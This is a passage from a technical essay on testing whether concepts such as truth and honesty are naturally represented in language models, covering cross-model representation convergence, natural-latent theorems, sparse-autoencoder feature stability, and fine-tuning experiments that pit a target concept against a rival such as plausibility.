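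The highest overlap between language and vision in that comparison was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level. Most neighbours still differ, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also concede that networks can't converge on information that one of them never receives. Their examples include the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. Honesty may well be like this, so agreement between vision and language models is a poor guide to whether it is a natural concept.

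Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the trend was due to chance similarity. They repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, took roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Calibration turns a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

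Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration may have removed the trend. Both earlier studies compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Gröger and colleagues also took the highest score in each shuffle, which correctly accounts for the search. But the layers with the highest chance score may not be the ones with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's best layer scores 0.45. If another layer of the larger model has a very high effective dimension, it can raise that model's threshold to 0.30. The calibrated scores are then 0.33 for the small model and 0.21 for the larger one, so the larger model appears less similar.

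Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. Two of the families have only three sizes each, so their correlations are weak evidence. When Shi and colleagues normalized the BLOOMZ activations differently, the middle-layer trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap turned strongly negative. Convergence in overall geometry therefore seems to be an open question, and even the neighbour result seems less secure than it first appeared.

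Researchers also disagree about how far the agreement about neighbours extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, and finds that more capable networks increasingly agree on the links, though much less on their lengths. The paper interprets this as convergence at a global scale. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the evidence is mostly local.

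For someone training a model, the comparison between seeds is more relevant than the one between language and vision models. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384, each input's ten nearest neighbours were closer to it, which made the test finer. The typical overlap between language and vision models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between seeds of Pythia-410M hardly changed. So models trained with the same recipe but different seeds seem to share fine detail that a language model and a vision model don't.

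Surprisingly, Usama and Chang found that 14 trained language models were less similar to one another than versions with random weights. On 800 reasoning problems, average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the random ones, while neighbour overlap was 0.435 and 0.592 respectively. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes networks less similar.

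The result is a good reason to report an untrained baseline with any similarity score, but the inference about training is more doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models reach a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, so the ranking may depend on which layers one averages. Training can also lower CKA while adding shared concepts, if it adds even more unshared variation.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, connect the two kinds of test by modelling an activation as a sum of directions for a few attributes of the input, plus noise. Under this model, networks that encode the same attributes tend to place the same inputs near each other, even if they weight the attributes differently. Shared concepts would therefore explain why networks have similar representation spaces, but the similarity doesn't reveal which concepts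 are shared. Bangachev and colleagues also found that representations align more closely across networks for common words than for rare ones. If the same holds for concepts, those with few examples in the training text should recur less reliably.

### When another learner must have the concept

All this evidence is about networks that happen to exist. Wentworth had hoped to prove theorems about convergence, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove one. It concerns two learners that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables, or latents. A latent Λ can meet two conditions:

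- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas, the temperature of the gas is approximately a natural latent. You can work out the temperature from either region alone, and once you know it, the state of one region gives you almost no further information about the other.

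Suppose each learner's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. By the theorem, the first learner's latent is a function of every mediating latent the second learner could use if and only if the first learner's latent is also redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it. The "if" part holds because a redundant latent is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and everything they share passes through any mediator. For the "only if" part, X₁ trivially mediates, so the second learner could use X₁ itself as its latent. The first learner's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂.

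The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε bits and redundancy by at most δ bits, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant latent is at most ε + 2δ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly. Whether the first batch has more heads or tails is nearly redundant, since the second batch predicts it with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Given the bias, a learner can therefore predict the first batch's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

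To apply this to honesty, let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a long transcript with one speaker. Redundancy requires that either half alone reveal whether the speaker is honest, which fails for someone who lies once. Mediation requires that nothing except honesty connect the halves, which is false because they also share a topic and a style. But the "if" part of the theorem only needs honesty to be redundant and the other learner's latents, taken together, to mediate. A learner whose latents fully explain how the two halves are related must then have the information about honesty somewhere in those latents.

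A trainer needs more than this theorem provides. It guarantees that some function recovers honesty from the other learner's latents, but that function may be as complicated as one that finds trees in a molecular simulation, so a linear probe may not work. Real networks also make only roughly the same predictions, and a researcher would have to show that the probed activations satisfy the theorem's mediation condition.

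The theorem also applies to rival concepts, such as whether a speaker *sounds* honest. Each half of a transcript probably shows this more reliably than it shows whether the speaker *is* honest. Two different concepts can't both be exact natural latents of the same X₁ and X₂, because each would determine the other. But both can be redundant, and then any learner whose latents mediate between X₁ and X₂ must have both.

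### A recipe or a network

If a concept recurs, that supports the claim that the training recipe tends to produce networks with the concept. Testing this claim takes many runs. Even if truth passes in all ten seeds, a recipe that failed to produce the concept in 26% of runs would still pass ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Extending the claim to other recipes is harder. Most public language models have similar architectures and learn from similar text, so agreement among them is only weak evidence about recipes that differ more. Models trained on different languages are more informative because their training data differ.

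A trainer needs to know whether a concept recurs across networks if they are about to pretrain one, or if they have to use small open models as stand-ins for one they can't examine. But many trainers have one pretrained network and will fine-tune that one. They can run the first three tests on it directly, and those results matter more than results from other seeds. If truth passes the tests in that network, the network still has the concept even if other seeds lack it, though the trainer should check that the probe didn't succeed by chance. If truth fails there but passes in nine other seeds, the probe is probably faulty or the training run unusual, and both possibilities are worth investigating before fine-tuning. Even if truth recurs in every seed and architecture, fine-tuning runs that start from the same network can differ in what they learn.

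## Look for the concept among sparse-autoencoder features

A probe for truth needs labels, and it finds whichever direction fits them best, even one that matters little to the network. For the fifth test, the researcher uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the activations into parts without labels, then checks whether one of the parts corresponds to truth.

### Building the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write these as

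z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ allows no negative strengths and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

where R(z) penalizes activity. In the standard design, R is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty. The newer TopK design has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues rebuilt GPT-2 activations of 768 entries from a dictionary of 16,384 features, with k = 64.

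Networks may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, with only a few concepts active at a time. If so, a dictionary can usefully have more features than the activation has entries, and an SAE that rebuilds activations from a few features might recover the network's own directions. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model this way, which might let them check, for example, that it will never lie.

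An SAE is useful for testing naturalness because it is trained without labels, so labels can't have created a feature that tracks truth. Its dictionary might also contain rival concepts that nobody had thought of.

### Finding and matching the feature

The researcher trains several SAEs on the same layer with different seeds, at each of several dictionary sizes. The researcher then runs labelled statements through the network and looks in each SAE for the features whose strengths best separate true statements from false ones. Because this step uses the labels again, a feature may be chosen by luck, and the risk is greater than when choosing among a network's layers. The best of 16,384 useless features with independent errors would average about 64% accuracy on 200 statements, so the researcher needs separate statements for the final score.

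Two features from different runs match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other runs in which it has a match. All the SAEs are trained on the same network, so comparing their features doesn't require the kind of map used to carry a probe between networks. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether another network has the concept.

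Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons for each feature. They call a feature stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A truth feature with matches in 91 of the 95 runs would score 0.958 and count as stable, but with 90 matches it would score 0.947 and would not. The standard error of such an estimate is about 0.02, so a researcher should report the score and attach no importance to which side of 0.95 it falls on.

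The 0.7 threshold is high enough to rule out coincidence, since the cosine similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within a few hundredths of 0. But it allows matching features to be up to about 46 degrees apart, so a feature along (0.71, 0.71) matches features along both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal to each other. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) also prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or have orthogonal directions but always be active together.

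The researcher should therefore check that matched features respond to the same text. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the strengths of matched stable features in SAEs for Pythia-70M. The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the rule seems to work well.

### How many features come back

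Early results were encouraging. Braun, Taylor and colleagues found that standard SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small with different seeds learned similar features (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024).

In January 2025 Paulo and Belrose reported much less agreement. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared only if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions matched. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

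Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance probability of about 0.75 on GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures are compatible with the 30% because they come from a smaller model, a dictionary an eighth of the size, and a looser rule that compares only decoder directions.

Switching off stable features also did much more damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. If the dictionary has a feature for truth, it seems more likely to be one of the stable ones.

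Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found what looks like the opposite. They ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause was a single direction that carried about 97% of the variance in the activations, because a few entries take enormous values. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with several tilted ones whose other parts cancel, as in

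(0.8, 0.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, 0)

Each seed produces a different set of tilted features. Removing one of them spoils the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that feature ranks as important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the share of top-50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The problem was mostly confined to the very top of the ranking, so it is compatible with the finding that stable features matter more as a group. Anyone who picks features by importance should exclude those that lie even slightly along the dominant direction.

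Other choices in training the SAE also have large effects on stability:

- Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with k = 64, but only 3% with k = 256.
- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE.
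- *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate calculation of the best strengths for each activation, and reports much more consistent dictionaries.

The network stayed the same in each case, so these differences come from the dictionary. Better training doesn't remove all the instability, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and still found about 8% of features unstable.

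Part of the remainder may come from directions that have no unique decomposition. An SAE can describe a plane, for example, with many different sets of directions. The unstable features in GPT-2 rarely recurred individually, but the subspaces they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

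This could easily affect the concept of truth. If a network has both a polarity-invariant and a polarity-dependent truth direction, an SAE might learn either one or a mixture, depending on the seed.

Few researchers will train 96 SAEs to study one concept. Lim and colleagues offer a classifier that needs only a single run to predict whether a feature is stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The most useful predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours recurred more often, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error in every SAE evaluation.

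### Random baselines

People often judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to interpret. In the usual test, a language model reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Two studies found that features can score well on this test even when little or no learning produced them.

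Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while keeping some parts random. One version had frozen feature directions and another a frozen encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The scores below compare fully trained SAEs with these baselines:

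| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version did best overall, but its directions need not be purely random. For example, 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times an orthogonal, meaningful one satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful vector. With fully frozen directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts was only 0.57 to 0.62, so learned directions do matter for some purposes.

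The exception is predicting a concept from one feature, the measure closest to the search for a truth feature. At one sparsity setting, SAEs with fully frozen directions scored 0.70 on it, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any concept by chance. Testing the feature on new statements doesn't rule this out, because a random direction can have a real correlation with truth that holds on those statements too. The researcher also needs to know how well the best feature of a frozen SAE does on the same task.

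In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, then scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

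The control suggests that the descriptions capture real structure, but that this structure may come from the text, since random weights largely preserve it. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They claim only that a high average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

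Recurrence is a better guide here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though many features still had convincing descriptions. Soft-frozen SAEs should also have few stable features. If two of them start from different random vectors and each adds 0.6 of the same meaningful direction, their features have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low to count as a match.

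### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. A single feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may split into separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one, an example from *A is for Absorption* (2024). A truth feature might similarly split into features for true statements about places, dates and so on, none of which would predict truth well alone.

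The researcher can check for splitting by fitting a probe to the single best feature, then to the best two, and so on. A sudden improvement suggests the concept has split. In the SAEs that *A is for Absorption* examines, adding a second feature greatly improved the detection of words beginning with L but hardly helped with N.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains, with gaps in it. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name. The sparsity penalty causes this, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose the network represents "Mary" as u and "Lily" as u + v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors for female names and for Lily in particular. Two dictionaries can rebuild both names perfectly:

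| Dictionary | Strengths for "Mary" | Strengths for "Lily" | L1 penalty for "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 1 on u | 1 on u, 1 on v | 2 |
| u and (u + v)/√2 | 1 on u | 1.41 on (u + v)/√2 | 1.41 |

Training favours the dictionary with (u + v)/√2 because it has a lower penalty and uses one active feature for "Lily" instead of two, even though the network treats Lily as a female name.

A truth feature could have such gaps too. In a set of 1,000 statements, half of them true, 150 of the true ones might be about capital cities. If a specialized feature has absorbed those, an otherwise perfect truth feature misses all 150 and scores 85%, although the two features together would score 100%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. In these measurements, a labelled probe defines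 what a feature should respond to, so even this measure of an SAE's quality depends on the labels that the method was supposed to avoid.

No dictionary size seems to be the right one. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE, which shows it had been missing information. But SAE features often decomposed into combinations of features from a smaller SAE, so a bigger dictionary is not simply a more complete list of basic parts. If a truth feature appears at only one size, the researcher should check whether it has split or been absorbed at the others.

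### Presence, absence and instability

Suppose a truth feature recurs across seeds and sizes, works on new statements, and clearly beats the best feature from a frozen SAE and from an SAE trained on a random network. Then a direction for truth, or for something correlated with it, helps describe the activations compactly. This is stronger evidence than a good probe score alone, because nobody used labels to construct the direction. But it doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Braun and colleagues warn that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computations, so the researcher still has to intervene on the feature.

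The absence of a truth feature in an SAE is only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore miss a concept that the network represents if the concept is rare in the SAE's training text. If a linear probe detects truth well and no SAE feature does, the most likely explanation is that the SAE missed the concept or split it across several features.

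The lack of a truth feature could also mean that truth accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. This might matter for fine-tuning, if concepts with larger signals gain influence faster. But the researcher can measure the variance along the probe's direction directly, which takes much less compute than training SAEs and is easier to interpret.

If a truth feature appears in one run and not in the next, the network can't have caused the change, because both SAEs were trained on the same activations. That one feature is too unreliable to support a conclusion, but its disappearance is no reason to think the concept itself is unstable. For each run, the researcher can then fit a probe to the group of features that best predict truth. If the probes are equally accurate and classify individual statements the same way, the features contain the information about truth in every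 run, and only its division among them depends on the seed.

If a trainer already has a good probe for truth, the dictionary is probably most useful for finding rival concepts that could also explain the labels on the fine-tuning data. The trainer can compare the labels with every feature at once and inspect the stable features that fit them best. If one of these features responds to text that sounds like an encyclopedia, the trainer has found a rival to test before training begins.

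## Train on examples that fit two concepts and see which is learned

A trainer who has a particular rival concept in mind can use a more direct method than the five tests to find out whether training would settle on it. They fine-tune a copy of the network on examples that fit both the intended concept and the rival, then check which one the copy follows where the two disagree.

### Four kinds of example

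A target and a rival divide all examples into four cells. Here they are for truth and plausibility:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | Both: "Lyon is in France." | Target only: "Bananas are slightly radioactive." |
| False | Rival only: "Lightning never strikes the same place twice." | Neither: "Lyon is in Peru." |

The trainer fine-tunes the network to label statements from the "both" cell as true and those from the "neither" cell as false. Truth and plausibility both fit these labels, so the trainer tests the network on the other two cells. If the network learned truth, it will label the statement about bananas true and the one about lightning false. If it learned plausibility, it will do the opposite.

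The result needs two controls. A network that can't learn truth will follow plausibility by default, so the trainer should fine-tune other copies on unambiguous data to check that the network can learn each concept separately. The trainer should also test the network on new statements from the "both" and "neither" cells, since a network that gets those wrong has learned neither concept.

Next, the trainer replaces a small share of the training data with disambiguating examples, which come from the cells where the concepts disagree and are labelled according to the target. The trainer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model at each of several shares, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and records how often each copy follows the target. The resulting disambiguation curve shows how many of these examples the model needs to follow the target rather than the other concept.

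As an invented example, suppose a trainer has room for 2,000 training examples and is choosing between two targets. One is truth, with plausibility as its rival. The other is following the user's instruction, and its rival is giving users what they seem to want. The trainer measures each concept's codelength on 1,000 labelled examples, then plots both curves:

| | Truth | Following the instruction |
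|---|---|---|
| Target's codelength | 200 bits | 300 bits |
| Rival's codelength | 100 bits | 450 bits |
| Rival's codelength ÷ target's | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows the target after 0 disambiguating examples | 15% | 80% |
| After 2 (0.1%) | 20% | 95% |
| After 20 (1%) | 45% | 99% |
| After 100 (5%) | 90% | 100% |
| After 200 (10%) | 99% | 100% |

Truth has the shorter code of the two targets, but it needs ten times as many disambiguating examples to reach 99%, because its rival is even easier to read. A trainer who had probed only the targets, and not their rivals, would therefore have made the wrong choice.

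### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT would classify "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Word overlap also didn't perfectly predict the training labels, since 10% of the overlapping pairs had a different label.

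Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The rival concept was always whether the number 2 appeared. When the target concept was whether the number 1 appeared, the two codelengths were similar, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained the rival without the target. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, its codelength was about a thousand times the rival's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contained the rival without the target.

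They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of target and rival. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the rival was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. Both apply to "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", while only the rival applies if "wound" becomes "wounds". For each pair, they looked for the smallest share of rival-only sentences that led to nearly perfect performance. The table gives the rank correlation between that share and three measures of extractability:

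| Model | Target's codelength | Rival's codelength | Rival's ÷ target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to its rival, the fewer disambiguating examples the models needed. For pairs with a high ratio, they learned the target without any. The target's own codelength predicted the number of examples much less well, and barely predicted it at all for RoBERTa and GPT-2. This may be because the targets varied less than the rivals, since the 20 pairs cover only three grammatical rules. Still, this result is the best reason to probe for the rival whenever one probes for the target.

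These results are weaker evidence for linear probes than they may seem, because Lovering and colleagues measured codelength by training the whole network to detect each concept, which is already a kind of fine-tuning. A linear probe on fixed activations might predict the outcome less well. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown that extractability causes the outcome. Perhaps concepts that were useful in pretraining become both easy to extract and easy to learn from for some common reason. One could test this by making a concept more extractable before fine-tuning and checking whether the network then needs less evidence.

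The tendency also appears in models that weren't pretrained. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict the label, training favours the one that was easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes even when a harder-to-decode feature predicts the label better.

### Preferences develop later than representations

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked how much pretraining a network needs before it prefers linguistic features to surface features. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. They paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". A network scores 1 if it always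 follows the linguistic feature when the two disagree, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and about 0.6 if it follows the linguistic feature in 80% of balanced cases.

Most models could learn either kind of feature from unambiguous data, although two of the linguistic features were too hard for models with less than 100 million words of pretraining. But on ambiguous data, all the models except the public one clearly preferred surface features. The amount of disambiguating data needed to reverse this preference fell as pretraining increased:

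| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating data at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Around 0%, depending on the pair |

A network can therefore represent a concept long before it prefers that concept in training, and a successful probe doesn't show whether the preference has developed. The result also gives some support to Wentworth's hope that pretraining on enough data favours the concepts people care about. But the preference depended heavily on the competing feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating data, but they strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic features. Whether a verb ends in "-ing" is also a much simpler concept than whether an answer is honest.

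Later training can change a network's preferences too. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put 16 ambiguous examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The original GPT-3 tended to label pairs of sentences by shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to label them by meaning. Disambiguating examples helped when a preference was weak but often failed when it was strong. This version of the test takes very little compute, but learning from a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the results are at best a rough guide to fine-tuning.

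### Reinforcement learning and the missing cell

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the design of Lovering and colleagues with GPT-2 and film reviews. They rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the target and negative text if it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the rival was the word "review" before the rating.

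When the target was the easiest to extract, the model earned a high reward on rival-only prompts without any disambiguating examples. For three harder targets, it needed 1%, 5% and 50% disambiguating examples, in order of difficulty. So the pattern seems to hold for reinforcement learning as well, at least in a small model.

Results on target-only prompts were mixed. More disambiguating data helped on the rating task, but on most of the other tasks the model never learned to handle these prompts. One possible reason is that the disambiguating examples Cruz and colleagues added, like those of Lovering and colleagues, were all rival-only, so the training data also fits the rule "the target and the rival both apply". A network that learned this rule would get every rival-only prompt right and every target-only prompt wrong. For truth, it would reject plausible falsehoods but also deny truths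 that sound wrong. A trainer should therefore include both target-only and rival-only examples, and report the error rate for each separately.

### The test on current models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar test on much larger models. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One concept, the Charter, is a set of rules that picks a crew by its qualifications and by how little work it has had. The other, Coin, picks the cheapest crew. The models trained on 8,192 examples in which both concepts picked the same crew. In other runs, 164 of these examples (2%) instead showed a choice that only one of the concepts would make. The table shows how often models with no earlier training on either concept then chose the Charter's crew when the two disagreed:

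| Model | Ambiguous data only | 2% favour the Charter | 2% favour Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 85% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 37% | 77% | 5% |

The smallest model could learn the Charter, since it chose the Charter's crew 96% of the time when every training example favoured the Charter, but 164 examples made almost no difference. In the larger models, 164 examples were enough for the Charter to win most of the time. The exact figures are uncertain, because most come from a single training run and the smallest model had a different set of test cases. Three other 27B control models, which differed mainly in how much unrelated text they were trained on, scored between 26% and 40% after ambiguous training. Baines and colleagues didn't measure how extractable the two concepts were, so their results confirm that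 evidence matters in current models but don't test whether extractability predicts how much evidence a model needs.

They were mainly interested in midtraining, which here means training a model on documents that describe a concept before fine-tuning it. Midtraining GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the Charter raised how often it chose the Charter's crew after ambiguous fine-tuning from 37% to 90%. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured Coin, the model chose the Charter's crew only 13% of the time.

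Baines and colleagues describe this as brittleness, but the labels favoured Coin, which fits all 8,192 examples, while the Charter fits 8,028. A preference from earlier training can only decide between concepts that fit the labels equally well. This weakens Wentworth's hope that a network trained on noisy ratings will keep using its own concept of human values, because if raters sometimes mark plausible falsehoods as true, their errors would also all favour the rival concept.

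The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks, without letting the model reason in writing first, midtraining on the Charter had little effect and the model mostly chose Coin. A trainer should run the test with the method they plan to use for the real training.

It's also important to test the model on the task itself. Two midtrained models, one trained on 2% Coin examples and the other on none, described and endorsed the Charter about equally often. Questions about their principles alone would have made them look nearly identical.

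### A rival that is easier to read after debiasing

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that when fine-tuning succeeds and the network follows the target wherever the concepts disagree, the rival often becomes more accessible in the network's activations.

They studied methods that train a weak model to rely on the rival, then use its predictions to guide the training of the main model. One of these methods minimizes the average of

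−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example on which the weak model gives the correct label 90% gets a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives it only 10%, the weight is 0.81. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the rival is misleading.

After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT was 38.9% accurate on sentence pairs where word overlap, the rival concept, points to the wrong answer. The most successful debiasing methods raised this to about 75%, but they also made overlap easier to extract with a linear probe. The probe's compression score, which is higher when a concept is easier to extract, was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Increasing γ made overlap even easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of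 rival and dataset, the methods that improved behaviour most tended to make the rival easier to extract, though each comparison covers only six to eight models. On another dataset, two methods improved behaviour while making overlap harder to extract.

One explanation for the rise in extractability is that a network has to detect overlap to treat overlapping sentences with more care. If so, the rise is harmless for now, since the network behaves better. But the results of Lovering and colleagues suggest that the network could easily return to relying on overlap if someone later fine-tunes it on ambiguous data. Nobody in these studies tested that, though it would be simple to do. Until someone does, good behaviour after debiasing is a poor guide to what the network would learn from further training.

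The side effect doesn't seem inevitable. *ALVIN* (2024) compares methods for choosing which examples people should label next. Earlier methods made word overlap and negation easier to extract, but its new method left them harder to extract than any other method did.

### Rivals that nobody listed

The test's most serious limit is that it only compares concepts the trainer has thought of. A network that always follows truth over plausibility may still have learned another concept that agrees with truth in all four cells, such as what experts believe.

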